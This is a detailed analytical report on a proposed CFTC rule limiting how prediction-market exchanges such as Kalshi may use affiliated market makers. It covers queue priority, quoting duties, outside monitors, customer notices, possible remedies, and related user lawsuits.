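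Making an affiliate stop trading while it holds an open position could be awkward. Suppose an affiliate has sold 800 Yes contracts on Dallas and not bought them back, and on the morning of the game the exchange finds that the affiliate has broken a condition. If the affiliate must close its position at once, it has to buy 800 contracts quickly, probably at rising prices. If it may keep the position, it has a bet against Dallas and no longer has to quote prices. The CFTC has not chosen between these options, and it asks how soon an affiliate should be able to resume trading.

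Willkie Farr & Gallagher distinguishes two conditions on the affiliate's trading, the queue rule and the market-making duties, from the exchange's duties to hire a monitor and notify customers. The draft does not make clear whether the affiliate would have to stop trading if the exchange failed only in its own duties, for example because a customer's app did not show the notice. The draft's definition of a permitted affiliate refers to all the conditions, but the monitor's annual certificate covers only the queue rule, the market-making duties and the exchange's conflict procedures.

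### Last in the queue

The CFTC calls its queue rule order-priority subordination. The exchange would have to fill the affiliate's orders after every other member's orders at the same price, even if the affiliate had posted first.

Suppose the affiliate offers 1,000 Yes contracts on Dallas at 52 cents. Trader A then offers 300 at the same price and Trader B offers 200. A buyer takes 600.

| Seller, in order of arrival | Contracts offered at 52 cents | Sold under time priority | Sold under subordination |
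|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | 1,000 | 600 | 100 |
| Trader A | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Trader B | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The buyer pays $312 either way. If Dallas's true chance is 50%, the sellers can expect to make a total of $12 before fees. Under time priority, the affiliate gets all of it. Under subordination, A gets $6, B gets $4 and the affiliate gets $2. The rule therefore directly benefits rival sellers, and buyers gain only if it leads more firms to compete, which the CFTC expects.

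The CFTC describes the rule as a self-adjusting limit. The affiliate can fill every order on a new contract with no other sellers, and its share shrinks as outside firms arrive. The CFTC therefore provisionally decided against capping the affiliate's share of trading, which would have required it to set and adjust caps for many different contracts.

Being last also exposes the affiliate to worse trades. In the example, it sells nothing to Ann, who wants only 100 contracts, because A and B can supply her. It sells only when somebody wants more than 500 at once, and that buyer may have just seen Dallas score. If the score raises Dallas's chance to 65%, the affiliate loses 13 cents on each contract it sells at 52 cents, with few 2-cent gains from ordinary customers to offset the loss. It might respond by asking higher prices or offering fewer contracts, which would hurt users where it is the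 main seller.

The CFTC estimated this cost at $750 a day, using Kalshi's 15-minute Bitcoin contracts as its example. It combined average net buying or selling of 520 contracts a minute with an estimate from Bartlett and O'Hara's study of Kalshi that measures how far trading moves prices, 0.001. Multiplying the two by the 1,440 minutes in a day gives $749, so this is probably how the agency got its figure. But 0.001 is the change in price per contract traded, so multiplying it by the number of contracts gives the total price change. Getting a loss in dollars would normally require multiplying by the number of contracts again. The CFTC itself calls the estimate coarse, and because it is based on Bitcoin contracts, it would be a poor guide to football.

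The CFTC also asks whether an exchange could evade the rule by changing how it fills orders. Some markets use pro rata matching, which divides a trade among sellers in proportion to the size of their offers. In the example, this would give the affiliate 400 contracts, A 120 and B 80. The proposed text seems to forbid that result, since it puts the affiliate last "at every price level", but a final rule could be more explicit.

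### Duties to quote on both sides

Any market maker or incentive program that covers the affiliate would have to state the affiliate's duties, how the exchange measures its performance and what happens if it fails to meet them. The affiliate would have to quote buy and sell prices continuously in every product it is obliged to cover, for a minimum number of hours and within a maximum spread. The exchange would file these terms with the CFTC.

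The proposal would bar an exchange from giving its affiliate easier terms than outside firms get in the same or a comparable program. The exchange would also have to let outside firms join any incentive program open to its affiliate, on terms at least as good. Together, these rules would stop the exchange from giving its own firm a private rebate, or the same rebate as outsiders for less work.

This would be a substantial change for Kalshi Trading, which under Rule 2.12 never has to trade any contract. It might have to accept quoting duties like those of Kalshi's outside market makers. The CFTC expects the change to cost little at exchanges whose affiliates already have market maker agreements.

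The proposed rule regulates any program "that applies to the affiliate market maker" but does not expressly require such a program to exist. An exchange could therefore argue that an affiliate outside every program has no duty to quote. That argument would contradict the CFTC's explanation that a genuine market maker has a contractual obligation to quote, but the agency could prevent it by putting the obligation in the rule itself.

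The CFTC also proposes to let each exchange choose the hours and spreads, because contracts differ so much. An exchange could choose hours that stop at kickoff, as Kalshi's main market maker program did for some sports in 2025. The affiliate could then build a position before a game and withdraw its quotes just as users most wanted to exit theirs. The CFTC could object when it reviewed the program. The CFTC asks whether the rule should instead set minimum hours, maximum spreads and minimum order sizes for all exchanges.

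### An outside monitor

An exchange with a trading affiliate would have to appoint an independent regulatory service provider. The provider would check the affiliate's finances and positions, review whether the exchange follows its conflict procedures, and certify every year that the affiliate meets the trading conditions. It would send the certificate and the analysis supporting it to the CFTC and to the exchange's board or compliance officials.

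The CFTC expects that the monitor will need detailed order and trade data from every market where the affiliate trades, with the affiliate's orders identified, to check the queue rule. An outsider would need much the same records to find out whether an affiliate gets special treatment. The monitor could see that the exchange had filled the affiliate's 600 contracts ahead of A and B, while A and B could see only that someone had been filled ahead of them.

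But the exchange's own staff would still be responsible for catching market abuse, such as the affiliate buying ahead of Frank's large order. The monitor's day-to-day surveillance would be financial, checking whether the affiliate has enough money and how large its positions are. The monitor would also review the procedures meant to prevent leaks of orders like Frank's, and its certificate would cover the affiliate's compliance with the trading conditions, but the proposal doesn't specifically require it to look for front-running. This omission is notable because the CFTC doubts an exchange can credibly police a firm whose profits it may depend on.

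Few organizations may qualify as monitors. The requirement builds on an existing regulation, which says a provider must be a registered futures association or another CFTC-registered exchange or clearinghouse. The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, is the only registered futures association. An exchange that didn't want to use the NFA might have to give its order data to a competitor. The CFTC asks whether other providers would enter the business and how it should define "independent".

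The agency's staff estimated that the certification work would cost around $2.2 million a year, made up of $500,000 for implementation, $1 million for software and $700,000 for cloud computing. The NFA's fee, currently $100,000 or $150,000 for exchanges, would be added to that, though it might change for this work. An affiliate earning 1 cent a contract would have to trade 220 million contracts a year to cover the $2.2 million. Kalshi Trading may have traded more than that in November 2025 alone, if its share of sports market making was close to the 6% limit that Kalshi gave. New exchanges most need an affiliate to get trading started, but the cost would be high for them, even if a monitor charged less for checking fewer markets.

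### A notice before each session

Before a customer's first order in each trading session, the exchange would have to explain that an affiliate makes markets there and how the two companies are related. The notice would also have to describe the restrictions on the affiliate, including its place at the back of the queue. It would have to be in plain language, appear in full rather than as a link to a rulebook, and stay on the screen until the customer acknowledged it.

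Exchanges would also have to make brokers deliver the notice, so someone who trades through a broker's app should see the same information as someone who uses the exchange's own app. The CFTC recognizes that an exchange has less influence over an app whose operator isn't a member. It might instead make brokers and other app operators responsible for notifying their customers.

Kalshi's users would learn much more from the proposed notice than they do now from the exchange's help page. But Ann would not learn whether the affiliate had sold her the Dallas contracts, or whether it was the only firm selling them. The CFTC acknowledges that a customer would benefit from knowing whether an affiliate supplies all the offers in a market. It even uses this to justify a notice in every session, since the answer can change between sessions, but the notice doesn't have to include that information. If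 a general warning appears every day, people may also start dismissing it without reading it.

The CFTC estimates that the notices would cost all exchanges combined $434,000. It is considering a cheaper version in which exchanges would notify each customer once, when the customer opens an account or first trades, and keep a permanent disclosure on their websites.

### Better prices, lone sellers and parlays

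The queue rule applies only among orders at the same price. If the affiliate cuts its offer to 51 cents while A and B stay at 52, the affiliate sells all 600 contracts and its expected gain rises from $2 to $6. This is ordinary competition, and it saves the buyer $6. A and B can get ahead of the affiliate again by matching its price.

The size of the price steps matters a lot, however. If the exchange allowed prices in tenths of a cent, the affiliate could offer at 51.9 cents and still sell all 600 contracts. It would expect to make $11.40, nearly as much as the $12 it makes under time priority, and the buyer would save only 60 cents. An exchange that wanted to weaken the queue rule could allow finer prices, and it might also have good reasons for allowing them. A and B could still match each new price, but they would have to keep watching for tiny changes.

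The rule also doesn't affect trades in which the affiliate is the taker. If Dallas scores and the affiliate buys Ben's outdated offer before he can cancel it, the affiliate has no queue of sellers to join. It might be closing a position it acquired while serving customers, or profiting from its speed. Only the ban on trading inconsistent with market making could stop such a trade.

Requiring the affiliate to let other traders go first would not protect users when the affiliate is the only seller. The CFTC concedes this and says the other conditions would then have to protect them. The most useful of these would be the limit on spreads, but it would restrict only the gap between the affiliate's buying and selling prices, so both prices could still be unfair.

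If a contract is worth 50 cents and the maximum spread is 4 cents, the affiliate could bid 48 and ask 52, as in the earlier examples, or bid 52 and ask 56. The higher quotes raise Ann's expected loss on 100 contracts from $2 to $6 before fees, although the affiliate has kept within the limit. Other traders could profit by selling Yes to the affiliate at 52 cents, but at Kalshi's standard rate the taker fee would consume $1.75 of the $2 gain on 100 contracts. A rival could make much more by offering Yes at 55 cents, which would also save Ann $1. If no rival appears, the affiliate can keep charging 56. The CFTC asks whether such markets need additional protection, perhaps including a cap on the affiliate's trading.

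The proposal is least suited to parlays. If the affiliate and an outside firm both answer a customer's request with a price of 16 cents, the queue rule would presumably favour the outside firm. But it wouldn't stop the exchange from showing the affiliate its rivals' quotes, as in Grace's case, so that the affiliate could undercut them. The ban on sharing information would have to prevent that. The CFTC cites Kalshi's combos as an example of this kind of trading and asks whether the queue rule would work for it and for large, privately negotiated trades.

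An affiliate can hardly quote both sides of millions of possible parlays continuously. An exchange might leave parlays out of the products its affiliate has to quote. But the proposal forbids directional positions except in connection with the duty to quote both sides, so an affiliate with no such duty for parlays might not be allowed to sell them at all. A more lenient reading would let the affiliate answer requests for parlay quotes as part of its general business, with very few of the intended restrictions. The CFTC would need to settle this before an exchange could know whether its affiliate may trade parlays, the exchange's most popular product.

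### Telling market making from betting

Under the proposed test, an affiliate could take a directional position only as part of its duty to quote both sides. O'Boyle noted on the day of the announcement that the CFTC had set no threshold for the size of such a position, apparently on purpose.

The agency had considered limiting the position an affiliate could hold at the end of a trading period. It understood that market makers typically finish a period "flat", with little or no net position. This assumption is doubtful for prediction markets, where most market makers seem to hold their positions until settlement. A strict limit might therefore have prohibited normal practice.

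An end-of-day limit would also miss many bets on sports. An affiliate could sell 800 Yes contracts on Dallas at noon, hold them through an afternoon game and have no position by evening because the contracts had settled. A limit measured at kickoff would catch this, but it would also force a firm to buy back contracts it had sold to willing customers, possibly at a loss.

A monitor could learn more from how a firm changes its prices as its position grows. Suppose two firms each quote a 4-cent spread and sell 800 Yes contracts on Dallas.

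| Yes contracts sold so far | Quotes of a firm trying to limit its position | Quotes of a firm that wants the position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys at 48, sells at 52 | Buys at 47, sells at 51 |
| 400 | Buys at 50, sells at 54 | Buys at 47, sells at 51 |
| 800 | Buys at 52, sells at 56 | Buys at 47, sells at 51 |

The first firm raises its prices to discourage buyers and attract sellers, while the second keeps selling cheaply. Both satisfy the duty to quote both sides and end up with the same bet against Dallas, but only the first seems to be trying to avoid that bet.

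Even this comparison can mislead, because the second firm may believe that Dallas has a 49% chance and be quoting around that estimate. A market maker that thinks everyone else is wrong will collect a one-sided position just by offering the prices it considers fair. To judge the firm's intentions, the monitor would need its forecasts and position targets as well as its trades. The CFTC's cost estimate for certification mentions order and transaction data but not these internal records.

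The ban covers the affiliate's trading on its sister exchange, but trades on other exchanges also affect the affiliate's total bet. A firm that sold 800 Dallas contracts on Kalshi and bought 800 on Polymarket US would have no overall stake in the game, but someone monitoring only Kalshi would see a large bet against Dallas. If the firm instead sold another 800 on Polymarket US, that person would see only half its bet.

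The CFTC has little evidence of how affiliates behave now. It expects them to trade to make markets, to hedge or to speculate, but it has no information on how much they do of each and could not estimate what they would lose under the ban. It asked exchanges to report which contracts their affiliates trade, how much of the liquidity or volume they supply, what terms they get and where their capital comes from. Full answers would provide far more information than the single month's figure Kalshi has given for sports.

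If an exchange funds its own trading firm, the firm's losses could weaken the exchange. The CFTC considered barring these firms from using money that came directly or indirectly from the exchange, but left this out because one parent company often funds both businesses. Kalshi's Rule 2.12 is stricter than the proposal here, since it already bars Kalshi Trading from using the exchange company's capital. Neither the rule nor the proposal would stop a parent from spending $10 million on its trading firm that it might otherwise have spent on the exchange. A separate requirement that an exchange hold enough to cover a year's operating costs would limit the harm to the exchange, and the CFTC asks whether this is sufficient.

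### Status in December 2026

Comments were due on 5 October 2026. By early December the CFTC had not announced a final rule, so the proposal's restrictions don't bind anyone yet. Kalshi Trading can continue trading under Rule 2.12 and the general federal requirements, without its orders going to the back of the queue.

On the last day for comments, PTG (2026) sent the CFTC a letter urging it to prohibit principal trading by exchanges' affiliates, according to Targeted News Service. PTG is a trade association for firms that trade with their own money, and these firms compete with the affiliates for the same trades.

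In the meantime, the CFTC completed a different rule on event contracts. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) carried the agency's announcement on 23 November. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the rule moves event contracts to the reporting system for futures from 29 January 2027 and makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities. This may help the CFTC see what an affiliate holds, but it doesn't restrict the affiliate's trading.

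The final rule on affiliates could differ considerably from the draft. Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* (2026) counts 77 numbered questions in the notice, about options ranging from outright bans to lighter requirements, and takes them as a sign that the CFTC is open to changes. The agency asks whether the restrictions should apply only in markets open to ordinary customers, or only where an affiliate does a significant part of the trading. Its chairman, Michael Selig, cast the only recorded vote for the proposal.

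The CFTC has not proposed a compliance date. It asks how long exchanges would need to change their matching systems and hire monitors, and whether affiliates that are already trading should get a transition period. Kalshi Trading could therefore keep its current place in the queue for some time after the CFTC adopts a rule.

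## Whether an exchange's own market maker should be allowed

The CFTC has asked the public whether to drop its proposed exception for market makers and ban exchanges' affiliates from all trading for their own accounts. Supporters of the exception argue that new and thinly traded markets would often have no prices without an affiliate to quote them. Opponents argue that nobody can rely on an operator to run a fair market while it shares in its affiliate's profits, whatever procedures it follows.

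### Getting a new exchange started

Market makers avoid a new exchange because it has few traders, and without their prices few traders join. Suppose an outside firm would have to spend $300,000 a year on staff, data and software to quote there, and expects to earn 1 cent a contract. It would need to trade 30 million contracts a year to break even. If it expects to trade only 5 million in the first year, it would lose $250,000, so it waits.

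An affiliate with the same costs would lose the same $250,000, but its group would also collect the takers' fees. These fees would be 1.75 cents a contract, or $87,500 in total, at Kalshi's standard rate and a price of 50 cents. The group would also keep the fees from any later growth, so it can justify an early loss that an outside firm would refuse.

Kalshi's early years fit this account. Kalshi said that spreads widened when its affiliate had to stop trading in 2021. Susquehanna, its first known outside partner, joined almost three years after the affiliate. But Kalshi had less need to recruit outside firms while it had its own market maker, so the delay doesn't show that no outside firm would have joined sooner for a fee.

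Cboe (2023), an exchange company, told the CFTC that it saw no "obvious need" to let an exchange's affiliate supply quotes on an ongoing basis, because the exchange can pay outside firms through an incentive program. For example, if an outside firm would lose $250,000 in its first year, the exchange could pay it that amount so that it breaks even. An affiliate would have lost the same amount, so the operator's group is no worse off paying the outside firm.

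The CFTC answers that incentive programs and affiliates are not perfect substitutes, at least for an unproven exchange or for many thinly traded contracts. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. An outside firm that knows the exchange has no alternative can demand more than $250,000. It may also do only the minimum its agreement requires, whereas an affiliate gains if the exchange grows. The exchange could give the outside firm a similar motive by paying it partly in shares, as Kalshi and Polymarket reportedly planned to do with Jump.

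### Thousands of small contracts

The CFTC's second reason is that prediction markets keep listing small, short-lived contracts, and outside firms will concentrate on the few with the most trading. It therefore thinks an exchange will keep needing an affiliated market maker after its first months.

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on how many passes a little-known receiver will catch, and customers will trade 500 contracts at about 50 cents. An outside market maker that earns 1 cent per contract makes $5, so it will ignore the contract if pricing and watching it costs more than that. If the market maker is the exchange's affiliate, the two companies together make the same $5 plus $8.75 in fees, so they gain from quoting at any cost below $13.75. But the exchange could offer the $8.75 to outside firms, giving them the same reason to quote.

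Kalshi's Liquidity Provider Program auctions the job of quoting prices on some thinly traded contracts. It shows that outside firms will do this work for pay, although most groups of contracts had only one paid provider. None of the groups covered sports, so it is unclear how hard it would be to find a firm to quote prices on a contract such as one on a receiver's catches.

Parlays are a better test for sports, and they count against the CFTC's premise. They are the most numerous and shortest-lived contracts, yet outside firms compete to quote them because software can price another combination at almost no extra cost and parlay buyers tend to lose. Firms therefore avoid a small contract because they don't expect to profit from it, and the number of contracts on an exchange is a poor guide to how many would lack prices without an affiliated market maker.

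The CFTC doesn't know how many that is. The claim that affiliates fill a gap in small sports contracts is reasonable, but it will remain untested until exchanges answer the CFTC's questions about their affiliates' trading.

### Popular games

The case for an affiliate is much weaker in a game like Dallas against New York, where large outside firms already quote. Suppose Kalshi's affiliate had supplied 6% of the offers in the Dallas order book, including 36 of the 600 contracts at 52 cents. Kalshi has given 6% as the upper limit for sports. If the affiliate had left and nobody had replaced it, Ann would still have bought her 100 contracts at 52 cents. Someone buying 1,000 would have paid 53 cents instead of 52 for 36 of them, adding 36 cents to a $524 purchase.

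The effect could be larger if the affiliate often has the best price. It can quote a narrower spread than an outside firm because the fees it pays stay within the group, and its presence may push rivals to improve their prices. But users would probably lose little without the affiliate when several large firms are competing.

The CFTC's reasons for an exception therefore don't justify the one in its draft, which covers every contract. The agency asks whether its restrictions should apply only where the affiliate is significant in a product. That would lift the restrictions in popular games, where nobody needs the affiliate, and keep them in thin markets, where users might need it.

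An exchange's affiliated market maker is most useful in the same markets where its conflict of interest is worst. If the affiliate quotes every price in a market on a receiver's catches, users depend on it, and so does the exchange that is supposed to police it. A regulator that limits which contracts the affiliate may trade therefore can't remove all of the danger without losing some of the benefit.

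### Whether the affiliate makes way for others

The CFTC expects an exchange's affiliate to lose share as outside firms arrive, because the queue rule it has proposed would fill the affiliate's orders last. Kalshi Trading's share may have fallen even without such a rule. It supplied a substantial part of Kalshi's quotes in 2021, compared with at most 6% in sports in 2025. But Kalshi had almost no sports business in 2021, so the two figures cover different markets, and Kalshi Trading may still dominate some of the older ones.

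An affiliate could also help create the shortage of market makers it is supposed to fill. If outside firms stay away because they think the affiliate has an advantage, the exchange can cite their absence as proof that it needs the affiliate.

There is little sign so far that Kalshi's affiliate, Kalshi Trading, has discouraged other firms from trading on the exchange. Susquehanna and Jump both trade there. Other large firms have hesitated, but the reported reasons did not include affiliates. An affiliate might discourage more firms at a smaller exchange, where it would be party to a larger share of the trades.

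### Shared profit

Opponents start from the fact that the operator's group keeps what its affiliate wins from users. The CFTC accepts this and concludes that the conflict "inheres in the exchange's economic position". Even if an exchange followed its procedures perfectly, its owners would be better off when users lost to the affiliate.

In a letter to the CFTC, CME Group (2023), which owns four futures exchanges, similarly described an "inherent and stark conflict" when a firm trades for itself on its affiliated exchange. CME thought anyone arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks had "a very heavy burden".

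CME encouraged the CFTC to consider whether to adopt restrictions and closer supervision, but it did not ask for a ban. It said its concerns "could justify" considering stringent restrictions.

CME cited FTX and Alameda to support its view. It had warned the CFTC about their conflicting interests in May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed. In its 2023 letter, CME added that unscrupulous managers may give in to pressure to favour an affiliate, especially when markets are under stress or the affiliate is in danger of failing. CME was particularly concerned about affiliates that trade with leverage. Leverage matters less for sports contracts as long as they are fully collateralized, but the affiliate could still profit from confidential information.

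An exchange has a motive to favour any market maker it relies on, but the motive is stronger and more direct when it owns the firm. Suppose an exchange secretly gives a market maker an advantage worth 1 cent on each of a million contracts. If the market maker is an affiliate, the group gains the full $10,000. If it is an outside firm, the firm gets the $10,000 and the exchange gains only its goodwill, unless the firm pays for the favour. A ban on affiliates would still leave some temptation in place. If an outside firm supplied half of an exchange's quotes, the exchange would lose a great deal of fee income by suspending it, and might be tempted to overlook its misconduct.

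Part-owners fall in between, and CME and Cboe seemed to disagree about them. CME Group called the risk that an exchange would favour a clearing member linked to an influential owner "obvious and stark". Cboe thought existing rules could manage participants with a minority stake or a board seat. Susquehanna has a large minority stake in Rothera, at 45%. Rothera doesn't receive Susquehanna's trading profits, so the sharing argument applies less to Rothera than to Kalshi. The concern with Rothera is that a large owner could get the exchange to favour it.

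### Whether procedures can be enough

The operator's incentive matters little if the operator can't act on it. If an information barrier works, for example, the affiliate can't see Frank's order. CME Group itself remarked, in a passage on clearinghouses, that Congress had wisely chosen not to prohibit conflicts of interest, since companies can generally manage them. Opponents of affiliates therefore have to show that this conflict is harder to manage than others. Their best evidence is that the affiliate can profit directly from a leak and that the people responsible for catching leaks work for its sister company. Project Omega, the secret trading desk at the stockbroker ITG, showed that written barriers can fail.

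The CFTC's position is not entirely consistent. It says that procedures can't adequately reduce a conflict that comes from shared profits, but it proposes to let the affiliate earn profits from market making and share them with the group. It reasons that the harm comes from turning special advantages into trading profits and from the exchange's stake in directional gains, and that limiting the affiliate to genuine market making removes the main ways the harm occurs.

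That reasoning works better for directional bets than for the spread. A market maker can use confidential information without taking a side in the game. If the exchange shows its affiliate the parlay quotes from rival market makers, the affiliate can charge Grace 16 cents instead of 15 and then buy the separate legs to offset its risk. It would be exploiting her while doing what a market maker normally does. Only the ban on sharing information would prevent this, and the CFTC considers such procedures inadequate by themselves.

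The proposed outside monitor would partly address the concern, since it would not share the affiliate's profits. Whether that is enough depends partly on which side has the burden of proof. No known case shows a sports prediction exchange misusing its position to help an affiliate, and nobody has measured how much worse prices would be without affiliates. So neither side has met the burden, whether it falls on supporters, as CME suggests, or on opponents, who would have to show harm before the CFTC banned an existing business.

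### The commenters and their interests

CME and Cboe both compete with newer exchanges. Established exchange companies can usually attract outside market makers, so a ban on trading affiliates would probably do them little harm while depriving a newcomer of one way to get started. CME also owns a majority of the broker FanDuel Predicts, as O'Boyle notes, so it benefits from rules that are strict on trading affiliates and more lenient on brokers. According to InGame, CME was the only commenter in a separate CFTC consultation to be both a legacy exchange operator and a participant in prediction markets.

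Cboe took a consistent position in a later letter to the CFTC, complaining that another proposed rule failed to address the "more significant threat" from exchanges that operate alongside their own brokers or liquidity providers. Cboe also opposed overly prescriptive rules, so it was not asking for tighter regulation in general.

The best-documented responses to the July 2026 proposal came from groups that want the CFTC to go further. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked it to bar exchanges and their affiliates from trading on their own platforms, citing conflicts of interest and market risks, according to The Crypto Times' *Better Markets Urges CFTC to Ban Exchanges from Self-Trading* (2026). PTG, the trading firms' association, also asked for a prohibition.

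PTG's members would gain business if affiliates had to leave. In a letter on a different CFTC proposal, about which event contracts are against the public interest, PTG argued that targeted regulation serves the public better than broad prohibitions. That argument is compatible with its position on affiliates if a ban on them counts as targeted. Both positions also suit PTG's members, who would lose products to trade if the CFTC banned contracts.

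Public Citizen, a consumer group, took the broadest position in response to the CFTC's 2023 request. Slocum argued on the group's behalf in *Comments to CFTC On Affiliation* that affiliates' conflicts "cannot be successfully mitigated". The group wanted to prohibit both affiliated brokers and affiliated trading firms, which would close Kalshi Trading and end CME's arrangement with FanDuel Predicts.

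The Futures Industry Association (FIA) has both exchanges that list event contracts and brokers that bring in customers as members. In its April 2026 letter on prediction markets, FIA (2026) raised concerns about conflicts of interest at vertically integrated exchanges, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA and FIA Urge CFTC to Clarify Regulatory Approach to Prediction Markets*. FIA (2023) had supported letting exchanges police their own markets, but said that system needed a review whether or not the CFTC allowed affiliations.

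Kalshi and Polymarket have concentrated on jurisdiction. In the same April consultation, both urged the CFTC to keep exclusive control over event contracts, crypto.news reported. That doesn't show whether they would accept a queue rule for affiliates. Kalshi has an interest in keeping Kalshi Trading, and in 2021 it used an emergency procedure to keep it.

States have mostly objected to the sports contracts themselves. Gaming regulators from Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Missouri told the CFTC in April that the contracts resembled unregulated betting. In November, the attorneys general of 43 states and the District of Columbia asked the agency to withdraw a separate proposal on treating event contracts as swaps, a type of derivative, and to widen its exclusion for gambling (Tupikova, 2026, *State Attorneys General Urge CFTC to Withdraw Swap Rule*). Neither conditions on affiliates' trading nor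 a ban on it would meet these objections, because customers would still be betting on games outside state gambling law.

### Comparing the remedies

The CFTC considered five broad approaches, some of which it could combine.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it could cost users | Who has supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and internal procedures | Secret affiliates, and leaks if the barriers work | Almost nothing in prices or available bets | Most 2023 commenters preferred general principles, though not all discussed trading firms |
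| Conditions on the affiliate | Queue-jumping, private rebates and open betting on one side | Worse prices if the affiliate quotes less | The CFTC; CME Group suggested considering strict restrictions |
| Cap on volume | Dependence on the affiliate | Missing prices in thin markets, depending on the cap | No clear supporter |
| Time limit | Permanent dependence on the affiliate | Missing prices if outside firms come late | No clear supporter, but compatible with Cboe's view |
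| Full ban | The group's direct profit from users' trading losses | Fewer bets and wider spreads in thin markets | Better Markets, PTG and Public Citizen |

Disclosure takes little effort, but it doesn't change the operator's incentives. The CFTC rejected it as insufficient for trading firms. Its chairman, Michael Selig, described the conditions as a way to protect market integrity "without stifling novel market structures", in a statement published in Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rulemaking on Affiliations* (2026).

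A cap on the affiliate's share of volume in each market could do the most harm where users most need the affiliate. If the cap is 20%, the affiliate can trade one contract for every four that outside firms trade. It would never reach that limit in the Dallas game, but it could not trade at all in the market for the receiver's catches, where nobody else quotes. A cap on its share of the whole exchange's volume would restrict it too little, because it could be the only seller in hundreds of small markets and still account for less than 6% of the total.

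A fixed number of contracts would work better. If the affiliate could trade up to 5,000 contracts in any one market, it could supply all 500 on the receiver but only a tiny part of the millions on a game. The CFTC would still have to choose the number. CME Group doubted that volume caps would help with affiliated brokers, since volume doesn't measure risk, and the same objection applies here. An affiliate could still profit dishonestly on 5,000 contracts, though less than on 5 million.

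The right length for a time limit is hard to choose. A two-year limit, counted from Kalshi Trading's first trade, would have forced it to stop in June 2023, ten months before Susquehanna arrived. A three-year limit would have let the two firms overlap for about two months. The CFTC also considered a cap that tightens as outside firms arrive, but it thought the queue rule would achieve much the same thing with less administration. A time limit, whether for the exchange or for each new product, would not help with obscure contracts that outsiders continue to ignore.

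A full ban would be the easiest rule to understand, but the CFTC thinks it would disrupt the existing market most. Users who already hold a thinly traded contract could suffer more than new buyers. Suppose Ann owns 100 contracts on the receiver that are now worth 60 cents each. The affiliate bids 56 cents, and the next bid is 45. Without the affiliate, she would have to sell for $45 instead of $56 or wait for the result. A newcomer who can't buy at all may be better off on average. If the affiliate was asking 54 cents for a contract worth 50, the ban would spare him an expected loss of $4 per 100 contracts, plus the fee, although he might have been happy to pay that for an interesting bet.

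A ban would also need a broad definition of "affiliate." If it covered only firms under common control, an operator might avoid it by giving up control of its trading firm but keeping 45% of the shares. The operator would still receive 90 cents of the firm's $2 expected gain from Ann.

The CFTC asks which other conditions would reduce the conflict while still letting exchanges use affiliates to get markets started. It could require an exchange to offer the market making to outsiders first, much as Kalshi does in its auctions, and let the affiliate quote a contract only if nobody accepts. This would keep the affiliate out of the Dallas game but might let it quote the receiver's catches. An exchange that preferred its own firm could defeat the rule by offering outsiders too little, so the monitor would have to check the payment. A sensible minimum would be the fees the group expects to keep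 when its affiliate quotes the contract, or $8.75 for the receiver's catches.

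## Court cases about who users are betting against

Seven Kalshi users from six states sued the company in federal court in the Southern District of New York on 26 November 2025. They accuse it of advertising "peer-to-peer" trading while its affiliate, Kalshi Trading, bets against them. No court is known to have decided whether Kalshi misled them. Judges have spent more time considering whether states may apply their gambling laws to a federally supervised exchange, and the answer will also determine whose rules govern the affiliate.

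### What the users allege

The users' *Complaint—Class Action* (Pelayo, Tingle and colleagues, 2025) asks for the return of money wagered on Kalshi. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has wagered there, including people who won and people who never bet on sports. Besides Kalshi Trading, they are suing the exchange, the clearinghouse and the parent company.

Some of their allegations match what Kalshi says about itself, but others have no confirmation.

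| Allegation | Basis given in the complaint | What is known from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi Trading takes the other side of users' bets | A Kalshi representative's comment to the news site Sportico | True of some trades, as Kalshi acknowledges |
| The exchange company itself also makes markets | An article in *The Atlantic* | Unconfirmed, and Kalshi's rulebook describes only the affiliate as a trader |
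| Kalshi coordinates with its market makers to set the odds | "Information and belief" | Unconfirmed |
| Every parlay is a bet against the house | A parlay pays only if all its legs win | Does not follow, since an outside firm may be the seller |

Lawyers write "information and belief" when their clients think something is true but have no first-hand knowledge of it. The complaint also says that the house keeps about 30% of stakes on parlays and about 5% on single bets. Those figures are typical of sportsbooks and were not measured at Kalshi.

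Both sides agree that Kalshi's affiliate, Kalshi Trading, is sometimes the counterparty to users' bets. A Kalshi representative called it one of many "peers", and the users reply that it "is not a peer; it is the House." They disagree about what "peer-to-peer" leads a customer to expect. The users say that nothing in the sign-up process tells customers they may be betting against Kalshi. Kalshi can point to its rulebook, which names the affiliate, but a court may doubt that many customers read it before betting.

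### Whom a losing user could sue

Most of the case doesn't depend on the affiliate. The users argue that Kalshi would be breaking New York law even if its customers bet only against one another, because it runs a sports betting platform without a licence and charges a fee. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, lists 11 suits that users filed against Kalshi between October 2025 and April 2026. The group describes only two, *Hallman* and *Josephson*, as alleging that Kalshi misrepresents who users bet against. The *Pelayo* complaint also makes this allegation, but the group's summary omits it.

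Suppose Dallas loses and Ann wants her $52 back. Whether it matters who sold her the contracts depends on which law she uses.

| Law | Whom she could sue | Does the seller's identity matter? |
|---|---|---|
| New York General Obligations Law, section 5-419 | The winner, or whoever held the stakes | No |
| New York General Obligations Law, section 5-421 | The winner, within three months, if she lost $25 or more | Yes |
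| New York General Business Law, section 349 | A business that deceived her | Yes for "peer-to-peer", no for "legal" |
| California Penal Code, section 330, through the state's unfair competition law | Whoever ran a "banking" or a "percentage" game | Only in deciding which kind it was |
| Florida's gambling statutes | The winner, or whoever ran or promoted the gambling | No |

Section 5-419 could cost Kalshi the most. Suppose Ben sold Ann her contracts and the clearinghouse has already paid him the $100. If a court treated the contract as a prohibited bet and the clearinghouse as the stakeholder, Ann could still recover her $52 from it. The section applies whether a bet "be lost or not", so Ben might be able to reclaim his $48 as well. Kalshi would then owe $100 on a trade that earned it $2.19 in fees, even though it never bet against either of them.

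Under section 5-421, Ann could sue only the winner, so if Ben won, she would have no claim against Kalshi. To get around this, the users argue that Kalshi is a counterparty to every bet because it bears the credit risk. That argument seems weak, because the clearinghouse passes the loser's money to the winner and keeps none of it. If Kalshi Trading was the seller, the winner would be part of Kalshi's group, but by Kalshi's own figures, that would be true of only a small share of sports trades.

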